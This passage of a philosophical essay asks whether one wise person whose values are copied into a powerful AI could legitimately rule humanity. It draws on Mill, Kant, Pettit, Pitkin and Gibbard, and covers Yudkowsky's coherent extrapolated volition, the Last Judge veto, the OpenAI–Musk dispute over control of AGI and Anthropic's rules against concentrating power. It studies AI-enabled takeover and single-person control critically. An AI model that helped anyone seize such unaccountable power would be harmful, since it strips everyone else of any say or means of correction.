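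Pettit seems right that Nora needs more than a repentant husband. Kolodny's notion of equal influence is also rather thin. It requires that two votes be equally likely to decide the outcome if we assume, artificially, that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. Kolodny admits that this allows gerrymandered districts and minorities that lose every time, and he leaves open whether equal influence is strictly necessary.

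Other critics doubt that unequal political power makes people socially unequal. *Democracy and Social Equality* argues from a series of cases that the two are at best contingently related. That may well be true of a minister or a judge who otherwise lives like everyone else. It is harder to believe of someone who has the final say on everything, everywhere, for good, although a modest Ada and a proud fisherman might still treat each other as equals. The argument from inferiority therefore gives people a strong complaint against a ruler who decides everything herself, but a much weaker one against a ruler who reliably lets them decide.

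### A people with nothing to do

A common saying in nineteenth-century Britain held that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, calls this a radical and dangerous mistake. He grants the despot good laws, honest officials and light taxes, but notes that this is a large concession, because a king would have to oversee every branch of the administration in every district with the same twenty-four hours a day as the humblest labourer.

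Ada's copy could largely solve that problem by running faster than any human being and in several places at once. Mill's argument would still apply, because he asks what would happen if someone did solve it. He says the result would be one man of superhuman mental activity "managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people".

Mill argues that people develop their abilities by using them, and that few will think hard about a matter if their thinking can't affect it. Under an elected council, the fisherman might have gone to meetings about quotas, learned to read a stock survey and argued with people from the next village until he saw their side. Once Ada sets the perfect quota, he has little reason to do any of this. Mill expects his sympathies to shrink as well, because people who have nothing to do for their country stop caring about it. They keep the skills of private life, and a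 few scholars carry on with science, but most people come to treat public affairs as something they can't control, like the weather. Mill thinks a good despot does more harm than a bad one in a civilised country, because a bad one leaves people with the spirit to resist. His example is the mild rule of Augustus, which he says prepared the Romans for Tiberius.

The evidence for this is uneven. Augustus is a single case, and Mill's stereotype of stagnant "Oriental" peoples proves nothing. His psychological claim is more plausible, but it also counts against mass democracy, where one vote in millions changes almost nothing and many voters learn very little as a result. Mill's argument seems to work best for juries, local councils and other bodies small enough for each member to matter.

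Ada is good, so she might see the danger and leave most decisions to other people. Mill considers a despot who does this by permitting a free press, letting towns run their own affairs and consulting an elected council, while keeping the final say. Much of the harm disappears, and people begin to form their own opinions. Eventually, the majority disagrees with him. If he gives way, he has become a constitutional king whom nobody can remove. If he refuses, he must suppress the opposition or fight it until it brings him down.

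This is close to the version of the proposal in which Ada has only a veto, except that Mill was sure the monarch would lose. Kings depended on their subjects for soldiers and taxes, but Ada, with a transformative AI, might depend on nobody. She could veto a change after people had campaigned for it for years. Mill says that the subjects of such a ruler would never forget that they were "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master". Pettit makes the same complaint. Mill's argument about passivity is different because it concerns what absolute rule does to people. An instrumentalist can therefore accept that effect as one disadvantage among others, and Ada can reduce it by leaving people real work to do.

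### Kant on paternal government

Kant's objection resembles Mill's but doesn't depend on people's abilities declining. In his 1793 essay "Theory and Practice", he describes a government that treats its subjects like small children who can't tell what is good for them, and who must wait for the head of state to decide how they ought to be happy. Kant calls this the greatest despotism imaginable. He holds that each of us may seek happiness in our own way, provided that we leave others the same freedom. A ruler who imposes her own idea of a happy life takes that freedom away, even if her idea is correct and her subjects remain as capable as ever.

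Only some of Ada's orders are paternal in this sense. Closing the bay protects other people's catch, and Kant allows coercion that stops one person from interfering with another's freedom. Moving the fisherman to a safer job for his own good would be paternal, even if he were eventually grateful.

Kant nevertheless allows a monarch to make laws that a whole people could have agreed to, and he denies subjects any right to rebel. His argument therefore limits how Ada may use her power but doesn't rule out her having it. She could meet the objection by stopping people from wronging one another and otherwise letting them pursue happiness in their own way, although someone chosen for her kindness might find this difficult.

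### When Ada no longer decides anything

Once engineers have fixed Ada's values as the AI's goal, she might find that the AI has closed her own favourite beach. She is hardly a master then, because she can't interfere with anyone at will, and changing her mind doesn't change what it does.

The fisherman may still have a master. Pettit counts as an agent any system that reliably pursues its goals across varied circumstances, guided by how it represents the world. He also holds that collective and artificial persons, such as corporations and states, can dominate people. An AI that plans and acts on Ada's values seems to qualify as an agent, and it has the power she has lost. If so, removing Ada would transfer the domination to the AI without ending it.

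A defender can reply that a fixed goal is not a will that might turn against anyone. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts an inner check if it makes someone unable to act, as a phobia can. Simpson himself denies that people can protect one another without relying on each other's will, but adds that machines might one day do so. If the AI were incapable of taking the fisherman's boat, it would not be his master.

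But the AI could still take the boat, and Ada's values direct it to do so whenever it judges that best. The fisherman has no control over that judgment. Engineers could instead protect his basic liberties with fixed rules that the AI couldn't override, whatever it concluded. That would answer more of Pettit's complaint, but it would also abandon much of the original idea of relying on a good person's judgment instead of written rules.

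Kolodny's complaint weakens much faster over time. Pettit summarizes him as holding that only individual, natural persons can rank above one another, and that calling someone inferior to a collective body is a kind of category mistake. Presumably it is also a mistake to call someone inferior to a machine. Ada had far more influence than anyone else on the day the engineers copied her values, and the staff who chose her had even more, but a child born a century later would have no relationship with any of them.

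The restriction to natural persons creates a problem when the copy decides case by case. The fisherman is Ada's inferior if the copy is Ada, or near enough, but nobody's inferior if it is only a machine that thinks as she would, even though he receives exactly the same orders. It would be odd if he had to settle the metaphysics of brain emulation before he knew whether he had a complaint. Pettit's definition avoids this problem because it applies whatever kind of agent holds the power.

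Mill's argument applies as strongly to the template as to the judge, because people become passive when they have nothing to decide, whoever or whatever decides for them. It would apply equally to an AI pursuing a goal that the whole world had voted for. It is therefore a reason to worry about handing public affairs to any very capable system, not a special reason to reject Ada.

### Status beside survival

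An instrumentalist may find these concerns overly fastidious. If the alternative to Ada's rule is extinction, the fisherman will be dead and unable to enjoy equal standing or exercise his faculties. Pettit and Kolodny aren't committed to preferring death to a kind master, and few people would choose death.

But, as with the village fire, an emergency doesn't justify everything that follows it. Mill accepts a dictator with absolute power in an extreme emergency, but only for a strictly limited time, and only if the dictator uses all of that power to remove whatever keeps the people from being free. He cites Solon and Pittacus, lawgivers of ancient Greece, as examples. On those terms, Ada would have to step down once the crisis was over.

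The choice is harder when permanent rule is slightly safer. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% if nobody takes charge, 11% if Ada rules for five years and then steps down, and 10% if she rules permanently. The danger is an excellent reason to prefer either arrangement to doing nothing. The instrumentalist can argue for permanent rule because, with eight billion people alive, reducing the risk by one more percentage point prevents 80 million expected deaths. The republican can object that it would put everyone, including all future generations, under a master. Pettit and Kolodny explain when someone has a complaint of this kind, but not how many lives it would take to outweigh it.

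## Whether one person can represent everyone else

A defender can agree that nobody should have a master and still deny that Ada is one. A union official who settles a pay claim decides for thousands of members, few of whom feel that they have acquired a master. Perhaps Ada's copy acts for humanity in the same way. It would then need a mandate with a source, a scope and usually an end. The official's mandate comes from the members, covers this year's pay and ends when the two sides sign.

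### Pitkin's kinds of representation

Most discussions of representation start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Her simplest definition of representing people is making them "present again" somewhere they are not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin found that people may mean that a representative is authorised to hold her position, is accountable to the people she represents, resembles them, symbolises them, or acts on their behalf.

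Authorisation is about how someone came to hold her position. The laboratory authorised Ada's copy to use its computers, and it could authorise her to act for the laboratory. But it could not authorise her to act for everyone else, just as a stranger could not authorise a lawyer to sell your house in your name.

Ada does better on one kind of accountability. *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins* (Mansbridge, 2005) separates the power to punish a representative from the older idea that she should give an account of what she has done. The account may go in one direction, as when a court publishes its reasons, or the two sides may question each other. Ada's copy could do both better than any politician. It could spend an evening going through the fish stock survey with the fisherman, and do the same with everyone else on the coast at the same time. But it gave no account during the weeks when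 nobody knew it was in charge, and if its answers don't satisfy the fisherman, he can do nothing about it.

Ada's strongest claim is that she acts on people's behalf. Pitkin's standard for this is "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". Ada meets the first half by assumption. The second half requires her to treat the fisherman as someone capable of judgment whose wishes could affect what she does, though she doesn't have to obey him. If they keep disagreeing, she owes him at least a good explanation. Someone managing the affairs of a patient in a coma also looks after the patient's interests, but the patient has no current wishes to respond to.

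Ada might manage this as well, since she is patient with people who disagree with her. She would then be doing what a good representative does. But a stranger who listened to you and argued your case brilliantly in court still would not be your lawyer unless you or the court had appointed her.

### Hobbes's sovereign

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes bases the right to rule entirely on authorisation. He thinks a crowd has no will of its own and cannot act until one person or assembly speaks for all of it. Its members therefore agree with one another to authorise the same sovereign, and each accepts the sovereign's acts as his own. If the sovereign closes a bay to fishing, a fisherman has in a sense closed it himself, so he cannot complain that the order wrongs him.

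Much of Hobbes's account suits Ada. It would explain how humanity, which has never acted as one, could do so through her, and it puts very few limits on what a sovereign may do. Hobbes also treats promises made out of fear as binding, so in his view a defeated population that submits to a conqueror to stay alive has authorised him.

Even so, Hobbes thinks the conqueror's right comes from the promise, not from the victory. A captive in chains who has promised nothing has no obligation and may escape if he can. The fisherman has no obligation either, because he first heard of Ada when her order arrived and has promised her nothing. The copy could ask him to submit now, and on Hobbes's view his agreement would bind him even if he gave it out of fear. Consent theorists who require a voluntary agreement would reject it.

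Pitkin has a different complaint, that such accounts set no standard for how a representative should behave. On Hobbes's account, a sovereign whose subjects have authorised him could ruin every fishing village on the coast and still represent the villagers perfectly. That is hard to believe. Authorisation seems to be part of representing people, but it can't be all of it.

### Representatives who follow their own judgment

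Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would give their wishes great weight, but that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to them "betrays, instead of serving you". Political theorists call a representative who relies on his own judgment a trustee, and one who follows instructions a delegate. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld thinks this distinction combines three separate questions: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgment she relies on, and how far she responds to the threat of losing her job. Ada's copy aims at everyone's good, relies on its own judgment and faces no such threat, so it is a trustee on all three.

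Burke's voters had chosen him, though, and by 1780 he had annoyed so many of them that he withdrew from the contest for his seat. He was also one of 558 members of the House of Commons. He called Parliament a deliberative assembly, and his judgment had no effect there unless he persuaded enough other members, whereas Ada's copy doesn't need to persuade anyone.

Ada more closely resembles the "gyroscopic" representative, one of several forms that Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, set beside the traditional politician who makes promises and then answers for them. Like a gyroscope, this representative keeps her own direction. Voters choose her because she already wants what they want, and in the pure case they have no power over her afterwards.

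Mansbridge thinks this often works better than close control, because someone who already wants to do a job is more likely to do it well than someone who has to be pushed. She also cites an experiment in which people solved puzzles over three sessions. The experimenter paid some of them in the second session only. In the third, when nobody was paying or watching, they solved fewer puzzles than people who had never been paid. Payment had apparently weakened their interest. A defender could argue that supervising Ada would similarly weaken the goodness that made her a suitable choice.

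But on Mansbridge's account, voters still have power over the legislature because they decide whose convictions go into it. She says they need good discussion when they first choose, reliable information about what motivates the candidate, and a fairly easy way to replace the representative. A well-chosen representative may stay until she retires. The fisherman, by contrast, did not choose anyone to represent him and knew nothing about Ada.

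A legislature also has several hundred members, each following their own principles, so one bad choice does limited harm. Mansbridge calls this form of representation "gyroscopic". She accepts that it fails the tests of accountability that theorists devised for politicians who make promises, and she judges it by how the whole system performs. If Ada decides everything, no wider system can make up for her faults.

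### Being accepted as a representative

People can also treat someone as a symbol, as many treat a monarch. Pitkin measures this kind of representation by how far the people represented accept the symbol. Ada might gain that acceptance in time, but it would prove little if her own copy had produced it.

In Rehfeld's theory, someone represents a group simply because the relevant audience accepts her as its representative, whether or not she has a legitimate claim to the role. This fits ordinary usage. When the United Nations seats a dictator's ambassador, she represents the country there and her vote counts, even though its citizens had no say in sending her.

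In Ada's case, the relevant audience might be the AI. If the engineers have built it to treat her copy's word as humanity's word, she represents humanity on Rehfeld's account. If a rival laboratory built its AI to treat Bea the same way, she would represent humanity too. So even if Ada counts as a representative, that doesn't help show that she has a right to rule. The philosopher Wendy Salkin makes a similar point about informal spokespeople, who may not know that an audience takes them to speak for a group. She denies that being treated this way authorises them.

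### Whether an average person would do better

The laboratory chose Ada because she is unusually wise and kind, so she resembles hardly anyone. If resemblance matters, the laboratory should have chosen someone ordinary.

A person who is typical of humanity in many ways is hard to find. Suppose we call someone average if she falls in the middle third of humanity on each of ten traits, such as age, income and willingness to take risks. If the traits were unrelated, only one person in 59,049 would qualify, or about 135,000 of the world's eight billion. With twenty traits, about two people would. Real traits tend to go together, so the true numbers would be larger. But some traits, such as religion, have no middle, so nobody can be average on them.

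There is one good argument for choosing someone in the middle, but it works for only one question at a time. Suppose the only question is how many tonnes of fish to catch, and everyone prefers quotas closer to their own ideal. No other quota could beat the middle person's ideal in a straight vote, because at least half the voters would prefer hers to any rival. But the person in the middle on quotas may be at one extreme on religious education, and Ada's copy would decide both.

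The political theorist Iris Marion Young gives the example of a Latino representative who speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. She thinks this problem arises whenever one person represents many, and that a representative's legitimacy does not come mainly from resembling them. Pitkin objects that defining representation as resemblance leaves no room for accountability, since a representative can resemble people without being answerable to them.

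An average person who became ruler would stop being average almost at once, because she would think a thousand times faster than everyone else and control the world's most powerful machine. Her resemblance to ordinary people might still help her guess what they would put up with, but it would not make her decisions theirs.

### Appointment, examination and election

The laboratory's method, appointment by the builder, is quick and might find somebody good. But only the staff take part, so they could at most make Ada their own representative.

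An expert examination would at least be open to people the staff had never met. But it would suffer from the hidden biases that Estlund worries about, and even a perfect examination could only show who was qualified. It would not authorize that person to represent everyone else, just as passing a bar exam does not authorize a lawyer to act for people who haven't hired her.

A world election would give Ada clients, people who had authorised her to act for them. If five billion people voted and 60% of them chose her, she would have the authorisation of three billion people, far more than have ever voted for any politician. The other two billion voters and everyone who didn't vote would not have authorised her, and the winner of a crowded race might have much less support. Mansbridge also warns that campaigns tend to attract ambitious people and to distort information. She thinks the 2004 American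 presidential campaign, which cost $718 million, left citizens not much better informed. Someone as patient and modest as Ada might also decide not to stand.

Despite these faults, election is the only one of these methods that gives the fisherman any part in the choice. It is also the only one that fits Burke's trustee model or Mansbridge's gyroscopic model of representation.

### What a lottery gives

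In a lottery among all eight billion people, each person would have about a one in eight billion chance of becoming the ruler. Nobody could campaign, bribe an official or write an exam that favoured people like themselves, and nobody could complain that the organisers looked down on them. Each group's chance would match its share of humanity, so a people that made up 2% of the population would have a 2% chance of the ruler being one of its members.

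The ancient Athenians filled most of their public offices by lot, and the political theorist Bernard Manin thinks this is what really separated their democracy from modern representative government. But most of their officials served for a year on boards with limited powers, and the Athenians elected their generals. If the world held a new draw every year, a group with 2% of the population would rule for about two years in every hundred, but with a single permanent draw it would most likely never rule.

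Lotteries are fairest when several people have equal claims to something they can't share, such as the last seat in a lifeboat. Suppose ten castaways draw lots to decide which of them will own the other nine. Each has the same chance of becoming the owner, but none of them had a claim to own the others, so that chance doesn't make up for what the nine suffer as slaves. After the world's draw, the fisherman would likewise have had his one chance in eight billion and would have no say in anything that followed.

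If the castaways all agreed to the draw beforehand, whatever authority the winner has comes from their agreement and not from the fairness of the lots. Similarly, a court picks jurors by lot, but the law gives the jury its power to decide, so a dozen people picked at random in the street couldn't convict anyone.

### Random dictatorship and Gibbard's theorem

Economists have a more technical reason to take lotteries seriously. In a method called random dictatorship, everyone ranks the options on a ballot, an official draws one ballot at random, and the top option on that ballot wins. Unusually for a voting method, nobody ever gains by lying about their preferences.

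In an ordinary election, voters often have reason to misstate their preferences. If you prefer Bea but think only Ada can beat a dangerous third candidate, you may do better by voting for Ada. Under random dictatorship, your ballot matters only if it is the one drawn, and then the candidate you named wins, so you gain nothing by naming anyone but your first choice.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that hardly any other method has this merit. He considered every method that uses people's rankings to give each option a probability of winning. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting a ranking, the method must in effect use chance to choose among simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ranking or limits the result to two fixed options. If there are at least three options, and an option can never win when everybody ranks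 the same alternative above it, the method must pick a dictator at random, although some people may have better odds than others.

Gibbard calls such methods "grossly defective", though a defender of the lottery could read this result as a recommendation. Part of his reason is that they treat compromise badly. Suppose the fisherman wants the bay open, his neighbour wants it closed, and each values his own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. Both value a short fishing season at 0.8. A fair draw between their ballots is worth 0.5 to each of them, so both would be better off with the short season. But neither ranks it first, so it can never win. Gibbard shows that if a method always avoids this kind of waste and nobody can gain by lying under it, then it must make one fixed person dictator from the start.

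The theorem concerns drawing a ballot at random, and the person whose ballot is drawn need not become the ruler. That would happen if everyone put their own name first, but people could instead name somebody they trusted. A woman whom 800 million people named would have one chance in ten of ruling. This seems better than a plain lottery because it uses some of what people know about one another. Even so, it protects honest voting at the serious risk of choosing a terrible ruler, and most people would accept some tactical voting to avoid that.

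### The danger from a small minority

A plain lottery cannot exclude a terrible ruler. Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals an advanced AI ought to have, noticed how serious this could be while examining a version of coherent extrapolated volition. This is the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on whatever existing people's extrapolated volitions agree about. In the version Cederborg criticised, representatives of everyone's extrapolated wishes bargain, and if they fail to agree, one of them is chosen at random to be dictator.

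Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added in 2023 to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, and illustrated it with numbers. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the heaven the others would create is good. Count the heaven as 1 and getting nothing at all as 0. For someone in the other 99%, the value of a random draw is then

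0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

For the 99%, drawing a dictator at random is slightly worse than getting nothing. They would therefore give up everything rather than let the bargaining fail, and the 1% could demand that the whole future be shaped to their wishes in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use a random dictator as the starting point for such a negotiation.

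He is criticizing the fallback in a negotiation, but the same calculation applies to a lottery for Ada's position, where nobody would have the chance to negotiate concessions from the cruel minority. The calculation also generously assumes that every other winner would create a heaven for everyone, not just for his own family.

The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. If 1% of people want a hell, the draw is worse than nothing only when the hell is more than 99 times as bad as the heaven is good. If only one person in a thousand wanted it, the draw would be worth about 0.9. The online essay *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that even ruthless people might want tolerable things after long reflection, at least compared with what an animal or a current AI system would come to want. That is a low standard, and the winner of a lottery would start giving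 orders before any long reflection. To limit the damage, a commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, which sets out Cederborg's objection, suggested forbidding any outcome that includes people who don't consent to being there. The reply was that this would prevent only some of the bad outcomes.

A simpler remedy is to draw more than one person. If 1% of people are dangerous, a single draw has a 1% chance of picking a dangerous ruler. If the lottery picks eleven people who decide by majority vote, the chance that at least six are dangerous is less than one in two billion. The laboratory could also screen the candidates, and being ordinary would count in a candidate's favor, since ordinary people do not want to create a hell. But somebody would have to design the screening, and the people it excluded would no longer have an equal chance.

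A fair draw can decide who gets a position without insulting anyone or favouring the powerful, which the laboratory failed to do. But it can't show that the winner is suited to the position, and it can give her a right to rule only if the people she is to rule, or someone entitled to act for them, had already created the position.

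## How AI developers have argued over one person's control

The position Ada would fill does not exist yet, and AI developers are the people most likely to create it. For more than twenty years, some of them have argued about whether they may reserve it for themselves or for someone they choose.

Yudkowsky (2004) made an early argument about fairness in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" and argued that they don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. This argument doesn't depend on the details of his proposal for combining people's extrapolated volitions.

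### Advice with your own name removed

Yudkowsky considers a man called Dennis who thinks he ought to own the world and complains that any other arrangement is unfair to him. Yudkowsky asks what everyone else would like him to do about Dennis, but he will delete their names from any advice before reading it, so they can't tell him to give them the world instead. Even a completely selfish person would then have to tell Yudkowsky to ignore people like Dennis.

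This test rules out only crude favouritism. Ada's laboratory could pass it with the rule "obey the wisest and kindest person available", which contains no names.

Yudkowsky also imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are close to building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They are skilled and cautious, believe they are good people, and know they might be wrong about something important. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in the same position, so that even he could not ruin the future of Islam. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that he could accept and that would still save him from his worst mistakes. They should follow the same advice themselves, since they may be making equally bad mistakes without knowing it. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell the American to take account of everyone in the world, because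 he would never agree to take account only of Muslims. Yudkowsky then asks what he would advise the terrorists to do, and follows that advice himself.

Yudkowsky says that programmers who search for leaders by their own standards of wisdom and kindness are "taking over the world by proxy". Terrorists who looked for the wisest and kindest person available, for example, would pick somebody whom terrorists consider wise and kind. The same objection applies to a laboratory that chooses a leader this way. Yudkowsky also asks what happens if the best people alive are not good enough. The AI would then have to work out what those people would want after further reflection, and it could do the same for everyone else.

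One critic on an online forum accepted that the terrorists should include everybody but denied that this put any obligation on him, because he could tell that their judgment was worse than his. Ada's laboratory could say the same, and it might be right. But the terrorists would say it just as confidently, so "Trust your own choice if your judgment is good" is poor advice for people who can't tell whether their judgment is good.

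Yudkowsky also favors fairness for a practical reason, to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting instructions. If Ada's laboratory plans to give Ada control of the AI, Bea's supporters have a strong reason to finish first, perhaps by skipping safety tests. They would have less reason to hurry if both laboratories planned to use the same fair procedure. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether cautious and well-meaning projects would still find something to fight over.

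Even if everyone gets an equal vote, the programmers still influence the outcome by deciding how to extrapolate and combine people's wishes. Yudkowsky acknowledges that handing a decision to humanity is itself a decision. If the programmers' first definition fails, he would let them try perhaps two more. He counts this as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no answer.

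### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky suggests that the programmers could appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to review the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it. The judge would answer 1 to allow the outcome or 0 to stop it, and could not ask for changes.

This power stays narrow only if the AI asks once. If the AI repeatedly divided the possible futures in half and asked the judge which half to keep, 33 answers would be enough to pick one future from more than eight billion.

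Judging the future an AI would create would be hard even for a fair-minded person. Yudkowsky notes that in 1800 even most American abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, so a judge from that time might have rejected the world of 2000. He expects that something about a good future would horrify us too. In one of his examples, the AI lets infants develop in the way their six-month-old minds would lead them to want, and they never become human adults. The judge sees weeping parents, reads a sophisticated moral justification and has to decide whether this is a reason to shut everything down. Yudkowsky says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not answer all of them correctly.

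According to a later page on Arbital, a programming mistake could destroy the world if nobody looks at the result, but a judge who looks may be tempted to reject it merely because she dislikes it. The page suggests limiting this temptation by telling the programmers only the judge's answer. The judge might even sit in a room with explosives that go off if she answers 0. The explosives would keep her quiet, but they would also give her a strong reason to answer 1.

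### Starting from a few people

Other forum writers thought Yudkowsky was wrong to include everyone. One proposed using only the extrapolated volitions of people who had won Nobel Prizes other than the peace prize. This writer argued that scanning billions of brains might be impractical and that some people would refuse. A small group of similar people would also have fewer conflicting wishes, so the AI would be more likely to find something they agreed on. The writer considered leaving everyone else out a trivial wrong compared with the joy and suffering at stake.

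Commenters replied that the prizes reward discoveries rather than moral character. They also worried that a group of similar people with unusually large egos might all go wrong in the same way. Even the writer who proposed the laureates rejected using just one person, since any individual might be a psychopath.

Another writer disagreed, and thought it would be safer and more reliable to start with the extrapolated volition of the AI team, or even of a single person. Decent people care about what happens to everybody else, so an AI that acted on their extrapolated volition would presumably treat everybody well. Starting with so few people also avoids having to decide how much agreement the AI needs among billions of people before it acts. If agreement must be nearly unanimous, a minority who believe that death is good for people could stop the AI from curing ageing. If a large majority is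 enough, 99% of people might agree to kill the other 1%.

This is a good argument for Ada. The AI would have to extrapolate only her values, which already include concern for the fisherman. But someone in the same discussion noticed that if reflection would lead Ada and the rest of humanity to the same conclusions, starting from her would be no safer than starting from everyone, apart from the technical advantage of having fewer minds to extrapolate. Any other safety advantage depends on other people's considered wishes sometimes differing from hers, and in those cases the AI would follow her wishes and give theirs only as much weight as she thought they deserved.

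Any selfish person could also argue that an AI following his own extrapolated volition would consider other people exactly as much as he wanted it to. That gives him, like Dennis, a reason to want the AI to follow his own volition, but nobody else has to agree on that basis.

### The "selfish bastards" problem

Including everyone would be harder to defend if most people turned out to be cruel. In 2004 Yudkowsky imagined that 80% of humanity might allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent conscious beings and torture them. He admitted that his proposal didn't rule this out, but refused to add a list of inalienable rights to prevent it. If he wrote down ten rights, he expected to get at least three of them wrong.

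Arbital's name for a similar case is the "selfish bastards" problem. Cederborg's calculation concerned a small minority who want to harm everyone else, but here the selfish people are the majority. Suppose 90% of people would, even after long reflection, choose a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. The people who built and paid for the AI would find this abhorrent. They could hardly go along with it out of fairness, because it would be monstrously unfair to the slaves. The page proposes the following procedure:

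1. The AI works out what everyone's extrapolated volitions agree about.
2. It works out whether the contributors to the project, weighted by how much each contributed, would on reflection accept that result or reject it. They can't amend it. If they would accept it, the AI carries it out.
3. If they would reject it, the AI starts again from everyone's volitions but leaves out any part that would, given unchecked power, act without concern for other people.
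4. The contributors' extrapolated volitions accept or reject the new result. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

The third step is appealing because a would-be slaveholder who thinks it is fine to act without regard for others can't reasonably complain when they leave that part of him out without asking. The contributors can also say that nobody may use their work to do something they would regret having made possible.

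That resolves the slaveholder's case but not the fisherman's, since he may be entirely unselfish and still have contributed nothing to the project. He would have an equal share in the first result but couldn't vote on whether to cancel it. Weighting the vote by contribution would also give a rich funder more say than a junior engineer. Still, the contributors could only reject what everyone else had agreed on, which is a much smaller power than Ada's.

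### Whose wishes count, and for how much

In a comment at the end of the Arbital page, a reader objects that giving equal weight to every living person is only one of many choices. In the reader's example, Alice favours it, but Bob wants to include every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their present influence. Dennis would count all the humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count people who would have existed in future generations.

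The commenter is especially doubtful that equal weighting would prevent a fight. It would drastically reduce the influence of many researchers, investors and regulators, the people best placed to cause trouble. Keeping the peace would mean giving each person enough influence to make cooperating worthwhile, and powerful people would need more than the fisherman. The commenter accepts that enormous economic growth could give everybody a happy, normal life. But many people also care what the rest of the world is like, and they can't all have their way.

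This objection is strong because it separates two aims that Yudkowsky treats together, preventing a fight and being fair. Carol's rule might be a good way to placate people who could start a fight, but most people would not call it fair. The rule also passes the name-deletion test, although it obviously favours Carol.

Arbital defends counting living people partly because they form a simple boundary and can object if the programmers leave them out. The ability to object explains why the dead don't count, but not why young children and uncontacted tribes do, since they can't object either. The page's better reason is that living people will have to live in the future the AI creates. But that also applies to people born later, whom nobody can scan yet.

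A defender of Ada can fairly say that somebody has to choose how to weight people. But every rule on the commenter's list would give the fisherman some weight of his own, though Carol's would give him very little.

### OpenAI and Elon Musk

In 2017 the founders of OpenAI, who included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, had to decide how much control one of them should have. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and they hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would surpass humans at many tasks. By 2017 they expected this to cost billions of dollars, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company.

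According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the chief executive role. Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between the two sides, wrote in September 2017 that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60%. Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails* includes his proposal that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company". The word "initial" suggests that his control could have decreased later.

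In an email excerpted in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Sutskever and Brockman objected that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they thought the negotiation had shown how much absolute control mattered to him. They admitted that they had been careless in not seriously considering what success would mean, because planning for it had seemed hubristic. They wanted to keep working with him, and offered to give up shares and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. Futurism quotes the email as saying that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". The Decoder reports that the email criticised Altman's pursuit of power as well as Musk's.

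The co-founders objected to a structure that would let Musk have this control, whatever he said he intended. Their objection did not depend on showing that he would use it badly, and it would also apply to Ada.

OpenAI, Musk's opponent in court, gives the fullest account of his reasons in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). He reportedly said he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it in the past. He wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars, and he said he needed and deserved a majority of the shares. When they discussed who would succeed him, he surprised the others by mentioning his children controlling AGI. His court filing instead describes him as insisting that any new company support the nonprofit's mission.

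Bad experiences with partners are a good reason to want control of an ordinary company, but they don't give the rest of the world a reason to accept one man's control, let alone his children's, over a technology that might govern everyone.

Brockman's notes from November 2017 also appear to record Musk saying he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash. If Arbital's contributors' vote had counted only cash, Musk would have held a majority.

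OpenAI turned down Elon Musk's terms, later explaining that it "felt it was against the mission for any individual to have absolute control". Musk left in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He also sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had abandoned the nonprofit mission.

The case went to trial in California in the spring of 2026. AP reported that Musk and Altman had both said they wanted AGI to benefit humanity and not be controlled by any one person, and that each side accused the other of seeking that control. Musk testified that he could have founded an ordinary company but chose a nonprofit "for the public good". Brockman described a meeting where Musk at first seemed willing to let Altman be chief executive, but in the end "said people needed to know he was in charge". The judge warned the lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks.

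The jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman did not have to decide who was right about control, because it found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors took less than two hours to reach that finding, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Musk and OpenAI's other founders both accepted in public that no single person should control AGI, which is some evidence that the opposite view is hard to defend openly. But a few founders decided the matter in 2017 by negotiating with one another, and refusing Musk control did not give any to people outside the group.

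### Rules against illegitimate power

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. Anthropic addressed power in much more detail in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the values and conduct it wants its AI model Claude to have.

Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help any individual or small group, including Anthropic, gain extreme power illegitimately, much as a soldier or an official might refuse to help someone seize power. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether others can hold that person to account and undo what they do, and whether they are acting openly. If Claude is persuaded that helping someone gain outsized power would be good, it should suspect manipulation.

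Ada's laboratory would fail on all of these points. It chose her itself, left nobody able to remove her and kept the arrangement secret. Her wisdom would not help, because Anthropic doesn't list wisdom among the things that make power legitimate. A brilliant argument for an exception for her ought to make Claude more suspicious.

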